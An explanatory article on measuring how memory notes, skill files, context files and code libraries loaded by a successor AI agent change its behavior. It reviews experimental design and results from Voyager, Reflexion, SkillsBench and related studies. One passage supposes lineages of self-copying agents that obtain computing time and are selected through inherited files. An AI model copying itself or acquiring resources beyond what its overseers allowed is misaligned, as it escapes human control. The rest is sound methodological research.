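# Measuring how strongly loaded memories and skill files change a successor agent's behavior

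## What a successor agent loads, and what it means for that to change its behavior

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program, called the harness, that lets it act. The harness sends the model a task, carries out the actions specified in the model's output (such as running a command, opening a file or searching the web), returns the results to the model, and repeats until the task ends. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, stresses that any test of an agent tests the model and harness together.

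The model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally don't change while the agent works, so the model itself keeps nothing from one run to the next. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes agents' repeated errors to this statelessness.

An agent that has spent an hour finding out why a project's tests fail can save a note about it, and the next run can start from that note. Stored state is everything an agent leaves outside its model weights for a later run to load, including notes, reflections, records of runs, code, and instructions. A successor agent is a fresh run, on the same model or a different one, that loads stored state from an earlier run. The effect of stored state on a successor's behavior is hard to measure, because the successor may load a file and ignore it, or do better with the file for reasons that have little to do with its content.

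### How an agent with fixed weights inherits anything

Stored state reaches a successor when the harness puts it in the prompt or the model opens it with a tool. Claude Code, a coding agent, uses both methods. According to Anthropic, every session begins with a fresh context window (the text the model can take into account at one time). The harness then inserts the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, and the top of MEMORY.md, an index of notes from earlier sessions. It loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of the index, whichever comes first. The detailed notes are in separate topic files, which are loaded only when the model opens them.

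Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which documents a similar feature for developers who build their own agents, gives an example in which a user asks for help replying to a customer-service ticket. The model calls the tool to list the /memories directory, and the developer's application returns two file names, one for customer service guidelines and one for refund policies. The model opens only the guidelines, finds an instruction to address customers by their first name, and moves on to the reply. It checks the directory because the system prompt contains an instruction, in capitals, to do so before anything else. For software projects that span many sessions, Anthropic recommends a more deliberate handover, in which the first session creates a progress log and a checklist of features, and each later session starts by reading them and ends by updating the log.

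If the weights do not change, any inherited change in conduct has to come in through the input. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, express this as a formula, which in a slightly simplified form is:

y = π(x, M(x); θ)

Here x is the new task, M is the store of saved material, M(x) is the part of the store that the agent retrieves for this task, θ is the weights, and y is the agent's output. If the task, the harness and the weights are held constant, only M(x) can make one group of runs systematically different from another, and any other differences are due to chance.

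*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) compares stored state to a shopping list. The list lets the shopper recognize items, which is easier than recalling them, without enlarging the shopper's memory. Stored state likewise changes the model's task without changing the model, so on this view a few lines of text can matter a good deal.

### The forms of stored state

Anthropic's examples of things worth saving include the fact that a project's API tests require Redis, a database server, to be running locally. An agent that discovered this by trial and error could pass it on in at least five forms, illustrated below with invented examples.

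Raw experience is a stored step-by-step record of the earlier run:

```
Step 14: ran `pnpm test`. 31 tests failed: "connection refused, port 6379"
Step 15: started redis-server, ran `pnpm test` again. All tests passed.
```

Zhao and colleagues define such a record as the observations, actions, intermediate states and rewards of a successful run, stored so that a later agent can refer to or replay them.

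Condensed experience is a short lesson, rule or summary distilled from earlier runs, failures included:

```
If the API tests report "connection refused", Redis is probably not running.
Start it before you look for a bug in the code.
```

Luo and colleagues distinguish two degrees of condensing run records. The first is a critique or correction of a single run, and the second is a rule that covers a batch of similar runs and is far shorter than their records. Reflexion, a 2023 agent design, keeps such lessons in plain language. Condensing can also happen between sessions. Dreaming, a feature taught in Anthropic's 2026 developer workshop *Agents that remember*, consolidates past transcripts into memory in batches.

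Executable skill code is a program that an earlier run saved and a later run can call:

```
def run_api_tests():
    start_redis(); return shell("pnpm test")
```

Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent also from 2023, built a library of code functions. The successor must decide to call a function, but the computer then executes the steps as written, so their execution doesn't depend on how the model interprets them.

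A skill file is a folder with an instruction text named SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts, that an agent can find and open during a task. The first line below comes from the file's header and the second from its body:

```
description: Runs and debugs the API tests. Use for any change in src/api.
Start Redis, then run scripts/test.sh and read the log it writes.
```

Under Agent Skills, the open standard for this format, an agent loads such a folder in stages. At startup it loads only the name and description of each skill. When a task matches a description, it reads that skill's full instructions, and while following them it may run the scripts or open further files. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) adds that the names and descriptions go directly into the system prompt, while the model has to issue a shell command to read SKILL.md.

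A context file is a project-level text that a coding agent loads at the start of every session:

```
- The API tests require a local Redis instance. Start it first.
- Run `pnpm test` before committing.
```

CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md are both context files. AGENTS.md works across many coding agents, and its maintainers say over 60,000 open-source projects use it. People write many context files by hand, but agents can also draft them (Claude Code has a command for this), and those drafts are stored state like any other.

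It is debatable how sharply these forms differ. In *SoK*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) say that memory holds what happened and a skill holds how to act. They define a skill as having four parts: a condition for when it applies, a procedure, a condition for when it has finished, and an interface through which an agent can call it. In *Memory-Skill Isomorphism*, Kang (2026) replies in effect that the same folder can hold both, with the most important memories in the description, an index in the body and the details in further files. For Kang, the two differ in how they should be updated, since an agent should append to its history but replace an outdated procedure. For measurement, how the text reaches the successor seems to matter more than whether it is called a memory or a skill, because text that is always in the prompt raises different problems from text that the successor must choose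 to open.

All of these forms except code are advice, which affects behavior only through the model's choices. Anthropic describes both CLAUDE.md and the agent's own notes as "context, not enforced configuration". A developer who needs a command to run before every commit can instead install a hook, which the harness runs regardless of what the model decides.

### From an available note to a different result

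Kang writes, "Knowledge that never re-enters the decision context cannot change an action." But entering the context is not enough. For an item to change behavior, it must be available to the successor, the successor must find, read, understand and follow it, and following it must alter the result.

In Claude Code, the chain can break at nearly every point. Automatic notes stay on the machine that produced them, so a successor on another machine has none of them. Index lines past the 200-line limit are not loaded, which makes the topic files they point to harder to find. The successor may not open a topic file even when the loaded index lists it. An instruction may be too vague to act on, which is why Anthropic advises developers to write "Run `npm test` before committing" instead of "Test your changes". If two instructions contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily. The successor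 may also read a clear instruction and override it because of its own knowledge or what it observes. Finally, it may follow the note about Redis without changing its behavior, because it would have started Redis anyway.

Kang groups these conditions into four stages, availability (A), delivery of the text (D), use (U) and the observable outcome (O), and multiplies their probabilities:

P(A, D, U, O) = P(A) · P(D | A) · P(U | D) · P(O | U)

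With some made-up numbers the consequence is easy to see. Say the note is always available, the successor opens it in 60% of runs and follows it in 70% of those. Say also that it completes the task in 80% of the runs in which it follows the note and in 50% of all others. It then follows the note in 42% of runs, and the average gain is 0.42 × 30, or 12.6 percentage points (pp). A note worth 30 pp to an agent that follows it shows up in the overall comparison as less than half of that. (The calculation assumes that the runs in which the agent follows the note are no easier than the rest, which a real experiment would have to check.)

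An overall effect of zero is even harder to interpret. As Kang points out, an experimenter who has not recorded how often the text reached the model cannot tell a weak lesson from one the model never received. The formula also assumes that each stage depends only on the stage before it, but text can affect behavior without passing through every stage. For example, a skill's description is in the prompt from the start, and it may change what the agent does even if the agent never opens the instructions.

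### Changed behavior and changed success

Anthropic's guide to evaluations distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of a run with its tool calls and intermediate results, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. Behavior is what appears in the transcript. Success is a judgment on the outcome, so an agent's behavior can change without affecting whether it succeeds.

A successor might have to fix a bug in the project with the Redis tests. Without the note, it runs the tests, gets 31 connection errors, reads two configuration files, works out that Redis isn't running, starts it and fixes the bug. With the note, it starts Redis immediately and fixes the bug. Both runs end with the same working code, so a grader that checks only the code finds no effect, even though the transcripts differ from the first command.

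Success can also change for reasons unrelated to the content of the notes, the simplest being chance. Suppose the successor solves a certain task half the time, whatever it loads. If an experimenter runs it once with notes and once without, the results will differ in half of all such pairs, and in a quarter of all pairs only the run with notes will succeed. One pair of differing transcripts is therefore very weak evidence that the notes had an effect, so a change in behavior has to mean a change in how often the agent does certain things over many runs.

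The comparison may also change more than the experimenter intended. Turning on Anthropic's memory tool gives the model a new tool and a new instruction in the system prompt, along with any notes in the directory, so even an empty directory could change how the agent starts its work. Notes also take up space in the context window, and Zhou and colleagues observe that memory and skills can compete for it.

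### Three questions about stored state

"Does memory change the agent's behavior?" can therefore mean several things, and each calls for its own comparison.

| Question | Comparison | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does having stored state matter? | The same task with the stored state and with none | The Redis note against no note |
| Does its content matter? | The stored state against text of the same form with other content | The Redis note against an equally long note about date formats |
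| Does it matter which of two libraries the agent loads? | Library A against library B, each from a real earlier run | Notes by an agent that starts Redis against notes by one that swaps in a fake database for the tests |

An agent might do better with stored state than without it merely because a block of text headed "lessons from earlier runs" makes it more careful. That would be a presence effect, the change caused by having some stored text in the prompt, whatever its content. A content effect is the change that appears when an experimenter replaces the content but keeps the form. Zhao and colleagues' "experience faithfulness" concerns content effects, since it is the extent to which an agent's behavior changes when someone alters its experience.

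Even a strong content effect doesn't show that it matters which library the agent loads. Irrelevant text might badly disrupt the agent's behavior while libraries A and B lead it to act alike, which would be unsurprising if two runs of the same model on similar tasks had written down much the same lessons. If the agent does act differently with A than with B, at least one of them must change its behavior compared with having no stored state. But the content may not be responsible, since A may just be longer than B.

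The comparison between libraries also bears on whether lineages of self-copying agents could undergo selection, which requires inherited differences that affect how many descendants an agent leaves. If all the agents share the same weights and harness, their lineages can differ mainly in the files they hand down. Suppose one lineage carries library A and another carries library B, but agents act the same whichever library they load. Then neither a user who keeps the better worker nor the agents' own success in obtaining computing time can favor one library, and the shares of A and B drift by chance. Unless a person or program sorts the files by inspecting them directly, selection can favor a library only if it changes agents' behavior in a way that affects how often they copy themselves.

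## Running the same agent with and without its stored state

An experimenter can test whether stored state matters by running the same tasks with and without it, keeping everything else equal, and taking the difference in results for each task. This is called a paired comparison, and each set of runs is called an arm. Most of the work is in keeping everything else equal, because an agent can pick up information from many places besides the files under test.

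Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, set out a detailed protocol for this. They designed it for skill files and treat memory as a second factor that they switch on and off. They published the design while the runs were still in progress, without results, so for now it's a guide to measuring and not evidence of any effect. Adapted to stored state in general, the procedure is:

1. Freeze the store. Copy the notes, run records or skill folders as the earlier run left them, and give every run in the "with" arm its own fresh copy.
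2. Fix the model version, the harness version, the sampling settings, the tools, the task prompts, and the limits on rounds, time and tokens.
3. Start every run in both arms as a new session, with a clean workspace and its own memory namespace (the storage area from which the harness loads memory).
4. Run each task several times in each arm.
5. Score both arms with the same checker, using a rule chosen before the first run.
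6. Subtract the scores task by task, then average the differences.

Freezing the store matters because a successor may write to it as well as read it. Dong and colleagues point out that repeated trials of a task stop being independent if the agent can read in the second trial what it learned in the first. In their memory-on mode, the agent may use memories of earlier successes, so they take their headline results from the memory-off runs. An experimenter studying the stored state itself needs runs with memory on, and has to reset the store before each one to keep them independent. If the store grows during the test, the experiment instead measures how fast the agent improves with practice.

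The frozen store shouldn't contain the answers either. The benchmark's leakage rule requires a skill to serve a class of problems and forbids including a particular task's output, its specific paths or constants, or commands that solve it directly. The easiest way to approximate this for notes an agent wrote itself is to collect them on one set of tasks and test them on another.

### Keeping the empty arm empty

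Dong and colleagues launch each memory-off run under five rules:

- They create a new temporary workspace for it.
- They never resume or continue another session.
- They don't let runs share history directories, caches or memory namespaces.
- They disable general memory or, where a harness doesn't allow this, give the run a fresh namespace.
- Afterwards they collect only artifacts, logs and metrics, and write nothing back into the context of a later run.

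The "without" arm can keep login credentials for the model's API, but not project memory that the harness loads automatically, which is easy to overlook. If an experimenter deletes an agent's notes but leaves a CLAUDE.md that the earlier run edited, the "without" arm still has stored state. Such leaks usually make the effect look smaller than it is. If the true effect of the notes is 30 pp and a third of the supposedly empty runs can read them, the measured effect is only 20 pp.

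The experimenter also has to decide whether "without" means no memory feature at all or the feature with an empty directory. With an empty directory, both arms keep the memory tool and its instruction, and only the notes differ. (Telling a content effect from a presence effect takes a further control.)

The machine an agent runs on can also introduce differences between the arms. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of whether agents would choose Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, when the prompt named no provider. The workspace belonged to a user called "azureuser", so "azure" appeared in every file path, and the agent picked Azure. The testers couldn't tell whether it would have done so anyway. They also saw agents skip authentication and simplify error handling in folders with names like "test" or "poc". A paired comparison could easily create the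 same problem, for example by running one arm in a folder called "with-memory", so both arms need the same neutral path.

Computing resources also affect scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the setups with the most and least resources scored 6 percentage points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. That gap is as large as many effects an experimenter might hope to detect. Harnesses also update themselves without notice, so Microsoft advises testers to record the operating system and all versions with every result. Alternating runs between the arms is an easy extra precaution, because an update halfway through then affects both about equally.

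### Repeats, and the difference for each task

An agent's success on a task varies from run to run, even with the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness in the model's output) at zero. Dong and colleagues therefore run every task three times in each condition. Their checker gives each run a score between 0 and 1. They average the repeats to get a score for each task, and average the tasks to get P, the score of the arm. They report two kinds of gain:

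Δ = P(with) − P(without)

g = Δ / (1 − P(without))

Δ is the agent's score with its stored state minus its score without it, and g is Δ divided by the gap between the score without stored state and 100%. A rise from 40% to 55% and a rise from 80% to 95% both give a Δ of 15 percentage points, but g is 25% for the first and 75% for the second.

Pairing the runs by task makes the effect of the notes easier to see, because tasks differ so much in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds 90%, 60%, 30% and 10% of the time on four tasks without notes, and 100%, 70%, 40% and 20% with them. The difference between the averages, 47.5% and 57.5%, is small compared with the 80-point spread among the tasks, but the gain is 10 percentage points on every task.

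Dong and colleagues compute a confidence interval for the gain by bootstrapping over tasks. They draw tasks from the suite at random, with replacement, until the sample is the same size as the suite, then recompute the gain using the same drawn tasks for both arms. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This treats the tasks as the main source of uncertainty, which seems right, since extra repeats only add information about tasks already in the suite.

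The benchmark's main weakness so far is its small number of tasks. The full plan has 3,168 runs, covering 11 models in four harnesses, but only four tasks, two from materials science and two from biology. If stored state had no effect and each task were equally likely to score higher or lower with it, all four would differ in the same direction one time in eight. Every resampled average would then differ in that direction too, and the interval would exclude zero. An interval with a nominal error rate of 5% would therefore show a false effect at least 12.5% of the time. Dong and colleagues' intervals will be hard to trust until they add tasks, which they plan to do.

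An average can also hide a change in consistency. An agent that always passes the same half of the tasks and an agent that passes every task half the time both score 50%, but the share of tasks passed on all three attempts is 50% for the first and 12.5% for the second. Anthropic calls this measure pass^k, where k is the number of attempts, as distinct from pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Stored state might well raise pass^k more than the average, by making an agent do reliably what it already does sometimes.

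### Voyager's code library

*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind on a Minecraft agent called Voyager. GPT-4 proposes a task, writes a JavaScript program for it and runs the program in the game. Error messages and feedback from the game go back into the prompt for another attempt, up to four attempts in all. A separate instance of GPT-4 judges from the agent's inventory and surroundings whether the task succeeded, and only a program that passes this check enters the agent's skill library.

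A smaller model, GPT-3.5, writes a short description of each new program, and an embedding model converts the description into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. For each new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for solving it. The harness combines this suggestion with feedback from the game, finds the five programs whose descriptions are closest to the combined text, and puts them in GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4 can then call, adapt or ignore them.

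In Wang and colleagues' own check on 309 samples, the search ranked the right program first in 80.2% of cases and in the top five in 96.5%. Searching larger libraries of similar items is harder. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), an embedding search over skill files ranked the right one first in 70.5% of cases when it had 5 similar files to choose from, and in 53.4% when it had 100. With 100, the right file was missing from the top five about a fifth of the time.

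Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with and without the library in two tests. The first measured how many prompting rounds (calls for new code) the agent needed to make progressively better tools, up to a limit of 160. The second put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it had not seen, with up to 50 rounds for each. Every figure comes from three trials.

| Task | With the library | Without the library |
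| --- | --- | --- |
| Wooden tool | 6 ± 2 rounds, 3 of 3 | 7 ± 2 rounds, 3 of 3 |
| Stone tool | 11 ± 2 rounds, 3 of 3 | 9 ± 4 rounds, 3 of 3 |
| Iron tool | 21 ± 7 rounds, 3 of 3 | 29 ± 11 rounds, 3 of 3 |
| Diamond tool | 102 rounds, 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| New world: diamond pickaxe | 19 ± 3 rounds, 3 of 3 | 36 rounds, 2 of 3 |
| New world: golden sword | 18 ± 7 rounds, 3 of 3 | 30 ± 9 rounds, 3 of 3 |
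| New world: lava bucket | 21 ± 5 rounds, 3 of 3 | 27 ± 9 rounds, 3 of 3 |
| New world: compass | 18 ± 2 rounds, 3 of 3 | 26 ± 3 rounds, 3 of 3 |

In the tool test, the agent fills its library during the same run, so the test doesn't really measure the library's effect on a successor. The library also made little difference to speed. Wang and colleagues report that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than earlier agents, taking 6 rounds against 92 for AutoGPT, a popular program that splits a goal into subgoals. But Voyager needed only 7 rounds without its library, so nearly all of that speed came from other parts of the harness. The library may matter more later in a run, when there is more to build on, since Wang and colleagues found that the agent's discovery of new items tended to level off without it.

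The new-world test is much closer to inheritance, since the agent starts afresh and keeps only its code. It is less clear how new the tasks were. Voyager collected none of the four target items in its three exploration runs, but it did collect a diamond sword and a clock, whose Minecraft recipes are close to those for two of the targets, a diamond pickaxe and a compass.

### What three trials per arm can establish

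On the pickaxe task, the agent succeeded in 3 of 3 trials with the library and 2 of 3 without it. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the library made no difference. Because only one of the six trials failed, one arm must have 3 successes and the other 2, whichever arm the failure falls in. The probability is therefore p = 1, and the result is no evidence of a difference in success. The diamond tool task had one success in six trials, so p = 1 there too.

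With three trials per arm, even the most extreme result, 3 of 3 against 0 of 3, gives p = 0.1. At the proportions seen in the pickaxe task, reaching p < 0.05 would take about 15 trials per arm (15 of 15 against 10 of 15 gives p ≈ 0.04).

The round counts are more informative. The agent was faster with the library on all four new tasks, by 6 to 17 rounds. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the compass result is hard to attribute to chance (a t-test on the rounded figures gives p between 0.02 and 0.03), but the golden sword and lava bucket results could each be noise. The 36 rounds for the pickaxe without the library must be an average over the two successful trials. Counting the failed trial at the 50-round limit raises the average to about 41, which widens the gap. So the library probably made the agent faster on these tasks. There's no good evidence that it made the agent more successful,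 but the agent without it already succeeded in 11 of 12 trials, which left little room for improvement.

Wang and colleagues also gave Voyager's library to AutoGPT, which failed all 12 new-world trials without it. With the library, AutoGPT made the diamond pickaxe once, the golden sword once and the compass twice, but never filled the lava bucket. Wang and colleagues conclude that the library is "a plug-and-play asset" for other agents. Pooled across tasks, the difference between 4 of 12 and 0 of 12 gives p ≈ 0.09, so the evidence is only suggestive. Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 trials without the library, so at least in this experiment the harness mattered far more than the inherited code.

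### Reflexion's written lessons

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) tested lessons written in plain language. The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator (a hand-written rule, a set of tests or another model) decides whether it succeeded. If it failed, a language model reads the record of the attempt and writes a reflection on what went wrong. The agent then starts the same task again with the reflection in its prompt. It keeps at most the last one to three reflections, and the loop continues until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the trials run out.

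In one example, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp in a simulated room. It finds both on desk 1, takes the mug, goes to desk 2 to look for a lamp, and fails. In its reflection, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt, it goes straight to desk 1 and succeeds. Its written plan is still to find the mug before the lamp, so the improvement apparently came from knowing the lamp's location rather than from the general advice about order.

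Retrying a task differs from inheriting notes for a new one. A note that records where a lamp is can help an agent retry a task in the same room, but in another room the lamp would be somewhere else, and only the note's general advice could still help. Reflexion's gains show that an agent can use a record of its own failure on the same problem, which is a much easier test of stored state than most successors face.

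Shinn and colleagues ran 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, and counted a task as solved once any trial solved it. This count can never fall, so it can improve with retries even if the agent learns nothing. An agent with a 30% chance of success on every attempt would solve 98.6% of tasks within 12 trials. The comparison is therefore fair only if the agent without reflections also retries, and here it did. The baseline was ReAct, an agent that alternates written reasoning with actions. After each failure, the experimenters reset it and let it try again without a reflection. It stopped improving after six or seven trials, while the agent with reflections solved 130 of the 134 tasks, an advantage of 22 percentage points.

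In one of two further experiments that removed parts of the method, Shinn and colleagues used 100 HotPotQA questions, which require combining facts from Wikipedia. They compared an agent that saw the full record of its last attempt with one that also saw a reflection on it. Adding the reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, which favors storing a condensed form of experience alongside the raw record. But the agent knew its last answer was wrong because the experimenters had checked it against the correct one, and a successor facing a new question would not have that information.

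The other experiment used GPT-4 on 50 hard programming problems in the language Rust:

| Version | Solved |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 alone | 60% |
| Reflections, but no tests of the code | 52% |
| Tests, but no reflections | 60% |
| Tests and reflections | 68% |

Shinn and colleagues infer that trial and error without reflection doesn't work on hard problems. They also infer that reflection without tests does harm, because the agent can't tell when its code is already right and keeps editing it. Both explanations are plausible, but each difference of 8 percentage points is a net difference of four problems. Even in the most favorable case, where reflections fixed four problems and broke none, a paired test gives p = 0.125.

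The gains also depended on the model and the task. StarChat-beta, a much weaker model, solved an average of 26% of HumanEval's Python problems over eight trials, both with and without Reflexion. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone (77.1% against 80.1%), apparently because the agent's own tests often passed incorrect code. On WebShop, a simulated online store, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent wasn't improving or writing useful reflections.

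### What later experiments changed

One change was to separate the tasks that produce the lessons from the tasks that test them. *ExpeL* (2023) introduced an agent that extracts insights from its experience on training tasks, then compared it with plain ReAct on separate evaluation tasks. It also tested the agent on one kind of task using insights from another. This setup is much closer to a successor's situation than a retry is, and remembering a detail from an earlier task, such as the lamp on desk 1, would not help the agent.

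Later work also used stronger baselines. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) compared Reflexion and other complex agents on HumanEval with simple strategies, running each agent five times. One of these strategies, called warming, retries a failed problem at a gradually higher temperature, which adds randomness. It was about as accurate as Reflexion, which cost over 50% more. Reflections are therefore a doubtful explanation for Reflexion's high HumanEval score, though they may still affect what the agent does.

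The same objection applies to libraries. LEGO-Prover, a theorem-proving system, saves lemmas (small proven statements) for reuse in later proofs. According to *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), it attempts each problem 100 times, with one part writing proofs from a shared library while another refines that library. TroVE, a related system that writes programs, generates 15 solutions per problem, only five of which import a function from its library, and takes a majority vote. A fair comparison needs to give the version without a library just as many attempts. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) made that kind of comparison for LEGO-Prover in *LLM Library Learning Fails*. LEGO-Prover's advantage over simply prompting the model vanished once they accounted for the computation used, and they found no evidence that it directly reused the lemmas it had learned.

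Which resources to equalize between runs with and without the store depends on the question. Dong and colleagues give every run the same limits on rounds, time and tokens, but don't count the resources used to build the store. That comparison suits someone who already has a store and wants to know whether agents should load it. For someone deciding whether to build one, the runs without it should also get the computing time that building it would take.

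## How much skill files and project notes change results

In 2026, experimenters made this comparison with far more trials than Voyager's three per arm, mostly testing skill files and context files. Curated skills raised success rates considerably, while context files made little measurable difference. The choice of tasks seems to explain this difference as much as the form of the text does.

### Curated skills on 87 tasks

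*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from eight domains, including natural science, finance and software engineering. Each combination attempted each task three times with a folder of skills curated by human experts and three times without it, for a total of 9,396 runs. Every run started in a fresh container, and test scripts scored the result. The task instructions never named the skills, so the agent had to notice and open them itself.

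In one task, agents have to use US Geological Survey data to work out which river stations are at risk of flooding. Without skills, the agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and their pass rate was 1.9%. The curated skill specifies the distribution that the Survey uses and the function calls for fitting it. With this skill, the pass rate was 68.5%.

Few tasks changed that much, but all 18 combinations did better on average with skills. Some of the results were:

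| Model and harness | Without skills | With skills | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 5.1 in OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | +25.7 pp |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | +24.8 pp |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | +18.2 pp |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | +15.8 pp |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | +11.1 pp |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | +4.1 pp |
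| Mean of all 18 | 33.9% | 50.5% | +16.6 pp |

These pass rates seem to include partial credit, but counting only fully solved runs gives 31.3% and 47.7%, nearly the same gain. The two rows for Claude Opus 4.7 suggest that the gain doesn't depend on the skills alone. Without skills, the model did about equally well in both harnesses, but the same skills raised its pass rate by 7 pp more in Claude Code than in OpenHands.

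The normalized gain (g in Dong and colleagues' protocol) calculated from the mean scores is 16.6 / (100 − 33.9), or 25.1%. Li and colleagues report 25.5% because they calculate g for each combination and then average the results. By either method, the skills closed about a quarter of the gap to 100%.

The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 pp) and much smaller in software engineering (11.6 pp) and mathematics (9.7 pp). Li and colleagues suggest that models learn a lot about software and mathematics in training, so a skill adds less there.

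On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the skills. This would be negative transfer, stored state that makes the agent loading it do worse than it does with none. But each task had 54 runs per arm (18 combinations, three times each), and even the largest drop, 7.4 pp, amounts to a net loss of four runs. Chance could easily produce that. Li and colleagues also compared transcripts and found some plausible causes: a skill might prescribe a needlessly heavy method, displace a better approach that the agent would otherwise have taken, or send it to a solver that it couldn't debug. So harm on some of these tasks is likely enough, but the pass rates don't establish it for any one of them. (Three of the combinations also tried skills that the agents had written themselves, and those did push the pass rate well below the no-skill level.)

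### Short skills, long skills and too many skills

Li and colleagues also sorted the tasks by the length and number of their skills.

| Skills supplied with the task | Tasks | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest quarter by text length | 22 | +19.0 pp |
| Second quarter | 22 | +21.5 pp |
| Longer, up to the 95th percentile | 38 | +14.5 pp |
| Longest 5% | 5 | +0.7 pp |
| One skill | 23 | +18.0 pp |
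| Two or three skills | 43 | +19.0 pp |
| Four or more skills | 21 | +10.1 pp |

They conclude that focused skills work better than exhaustive ones. That may well be right, but the rows cover different tasks, so they don't compare short and long versions of the same skill. A task that needs four skills probably differs in other ways from a task that needs one, and the figure for the longest skills is based on five tasks. Running the same tasks with a long skill and a shortened version of it would test the claim directly.

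### Whether the smallest gain is real

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went from 16.0% to 20.1%, with 261 runs in each arm (87 tasks, three times each). If all these runs were independent, the 95% margin on the difference would be:

1.96 × √(0.160 × 0.840 / 261 + 0.201 × 0.799 / 261) ≈ 0.066

The 4.1 pp gain is smaller than the 6.6 pp margin, so by this calculation the skills may have had no effect on this model.

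The runs aren't independent, though, because three runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. They therefore provide less evidence about how the skills would do on other tasks than runs of three different tasks would. If the three always agreed, each arm would have only 87 independent observations, and the margin of error would grow to about 11 percentage points. Pairing the arms by task narrows the margin because it removes the differences in difficulty between tasks.

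How convincing an average gain is depends on how it is spread over the tasks. A gain of 4.1 pp is about 11 extra successes. If 11 tasks each gained one success and the other 76 stayed the same, the margin calculated from the task-by-task differences would be about 2.3 pp, and the gain would be fairly convincing. If 30 tasks each gained one success and 19 each lost one, the average gain would be the same, but the margin would be about 5.2 pp, and zero would be well within the interval. Li and colleagues' published intervals treat the runs in each arm as independent, so readers can't use them to tell these cases apart. The overall finding doesn't depend on this, since 15 of the 18 combinations gained more than 10 pp.

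### Tasks chosen because skills help

The bigger problem with the 16.6 pp figure is that Li and colleagues selected tasks partly by whether skills changed the results. Reviewers ran each candidate task with and without its skills, and Li and colleagues rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference, as well as tasks that agents could solve without procedural guidance. They kept 87 of 400 submissions, though many of the rest failed for other reasons, such as unrealistic data.

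Suppose skills raise success by 20 pp on half of all candidate tasks and do nothing on the other half. The average gain across all tasks is 10 pp, but the mean gain on a benchmark that keeps only the first half will be 20 pp. Selecting tasks this way is reasonable for testing which agents use skills well, because a task on which skills make no difference can't separate good users from bad ones. However, the benchmark's mean gain doesn't describe tasks at large.

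Li and colleagues also selected the benchmark's skills, which average 10.1 on their 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills. They acknowledge that this is an optimistic scenario.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, go further and argue that the benchmark's skills are overfitted to its tasks. In their example, the task is to find flooding days at river stations. One skill explains how to download water levels, another gives the exact address of the flood thresholds, and a third contains code for counting the flooding days. Together they come close to a solution. Li and colleagues forbade skills that contain a task's answer and screened for such leaks. Both descriptions could be accurate, because each skill might be useful for many tasks while the three together happen to cover everything this task requires.

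### When the agent has to find the skill

Liu and colleagues tested how agents perform when they aren't given the right skills. They collected 34,198 public skills and reran 84 of the SkillsBench tasks with three models, each in its own harness, three times per condition. In the search conditions, the agent searched the whole collection and took the best five skills it could find.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
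| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curated skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, loading left to the agent | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Search, curated skills in the collection | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Search, curated skills removed | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

Claude's gain over having no skills shrank from 15.8 percentage points with the curated skills to 4.7 when it had to search for them and 3.0 when they weren't among the skills it could search. Some of the loss came before any search. When Liu and colleagues put unrelated skills next to the curated ones, the share of Claude's runs that loaded every curated skill fell from 49% to 31%, and its pass rate fell to 43.5%. Qwen's pass rate rose slightly in the same test. Searching added further losses, since even the best method put only 65.5% of the right skills among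 its top five results.

In the hardest condition, Kimi and Qwen scored 2.0 and 0.8 pp below their no-skill scores. Liu and colleagues infer that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models. That may be true, but the drops are equally compatible with no effect. With 252 runs per arm, the margin of error would be about 7 pp if the runs were independent.

The same study partly avoids the selection problem by also testing agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks whose designers didn't have skills in mind. When agents searched the public collection for help with these tasks, the change was +3.7 pp for Claude, +4.0 pp for Kimi and −0.5 pp for Qwen. Chance could account for all three changes, but they are probably a better guide than 16.6 pp to how public skills affect results on an arbitrary task.

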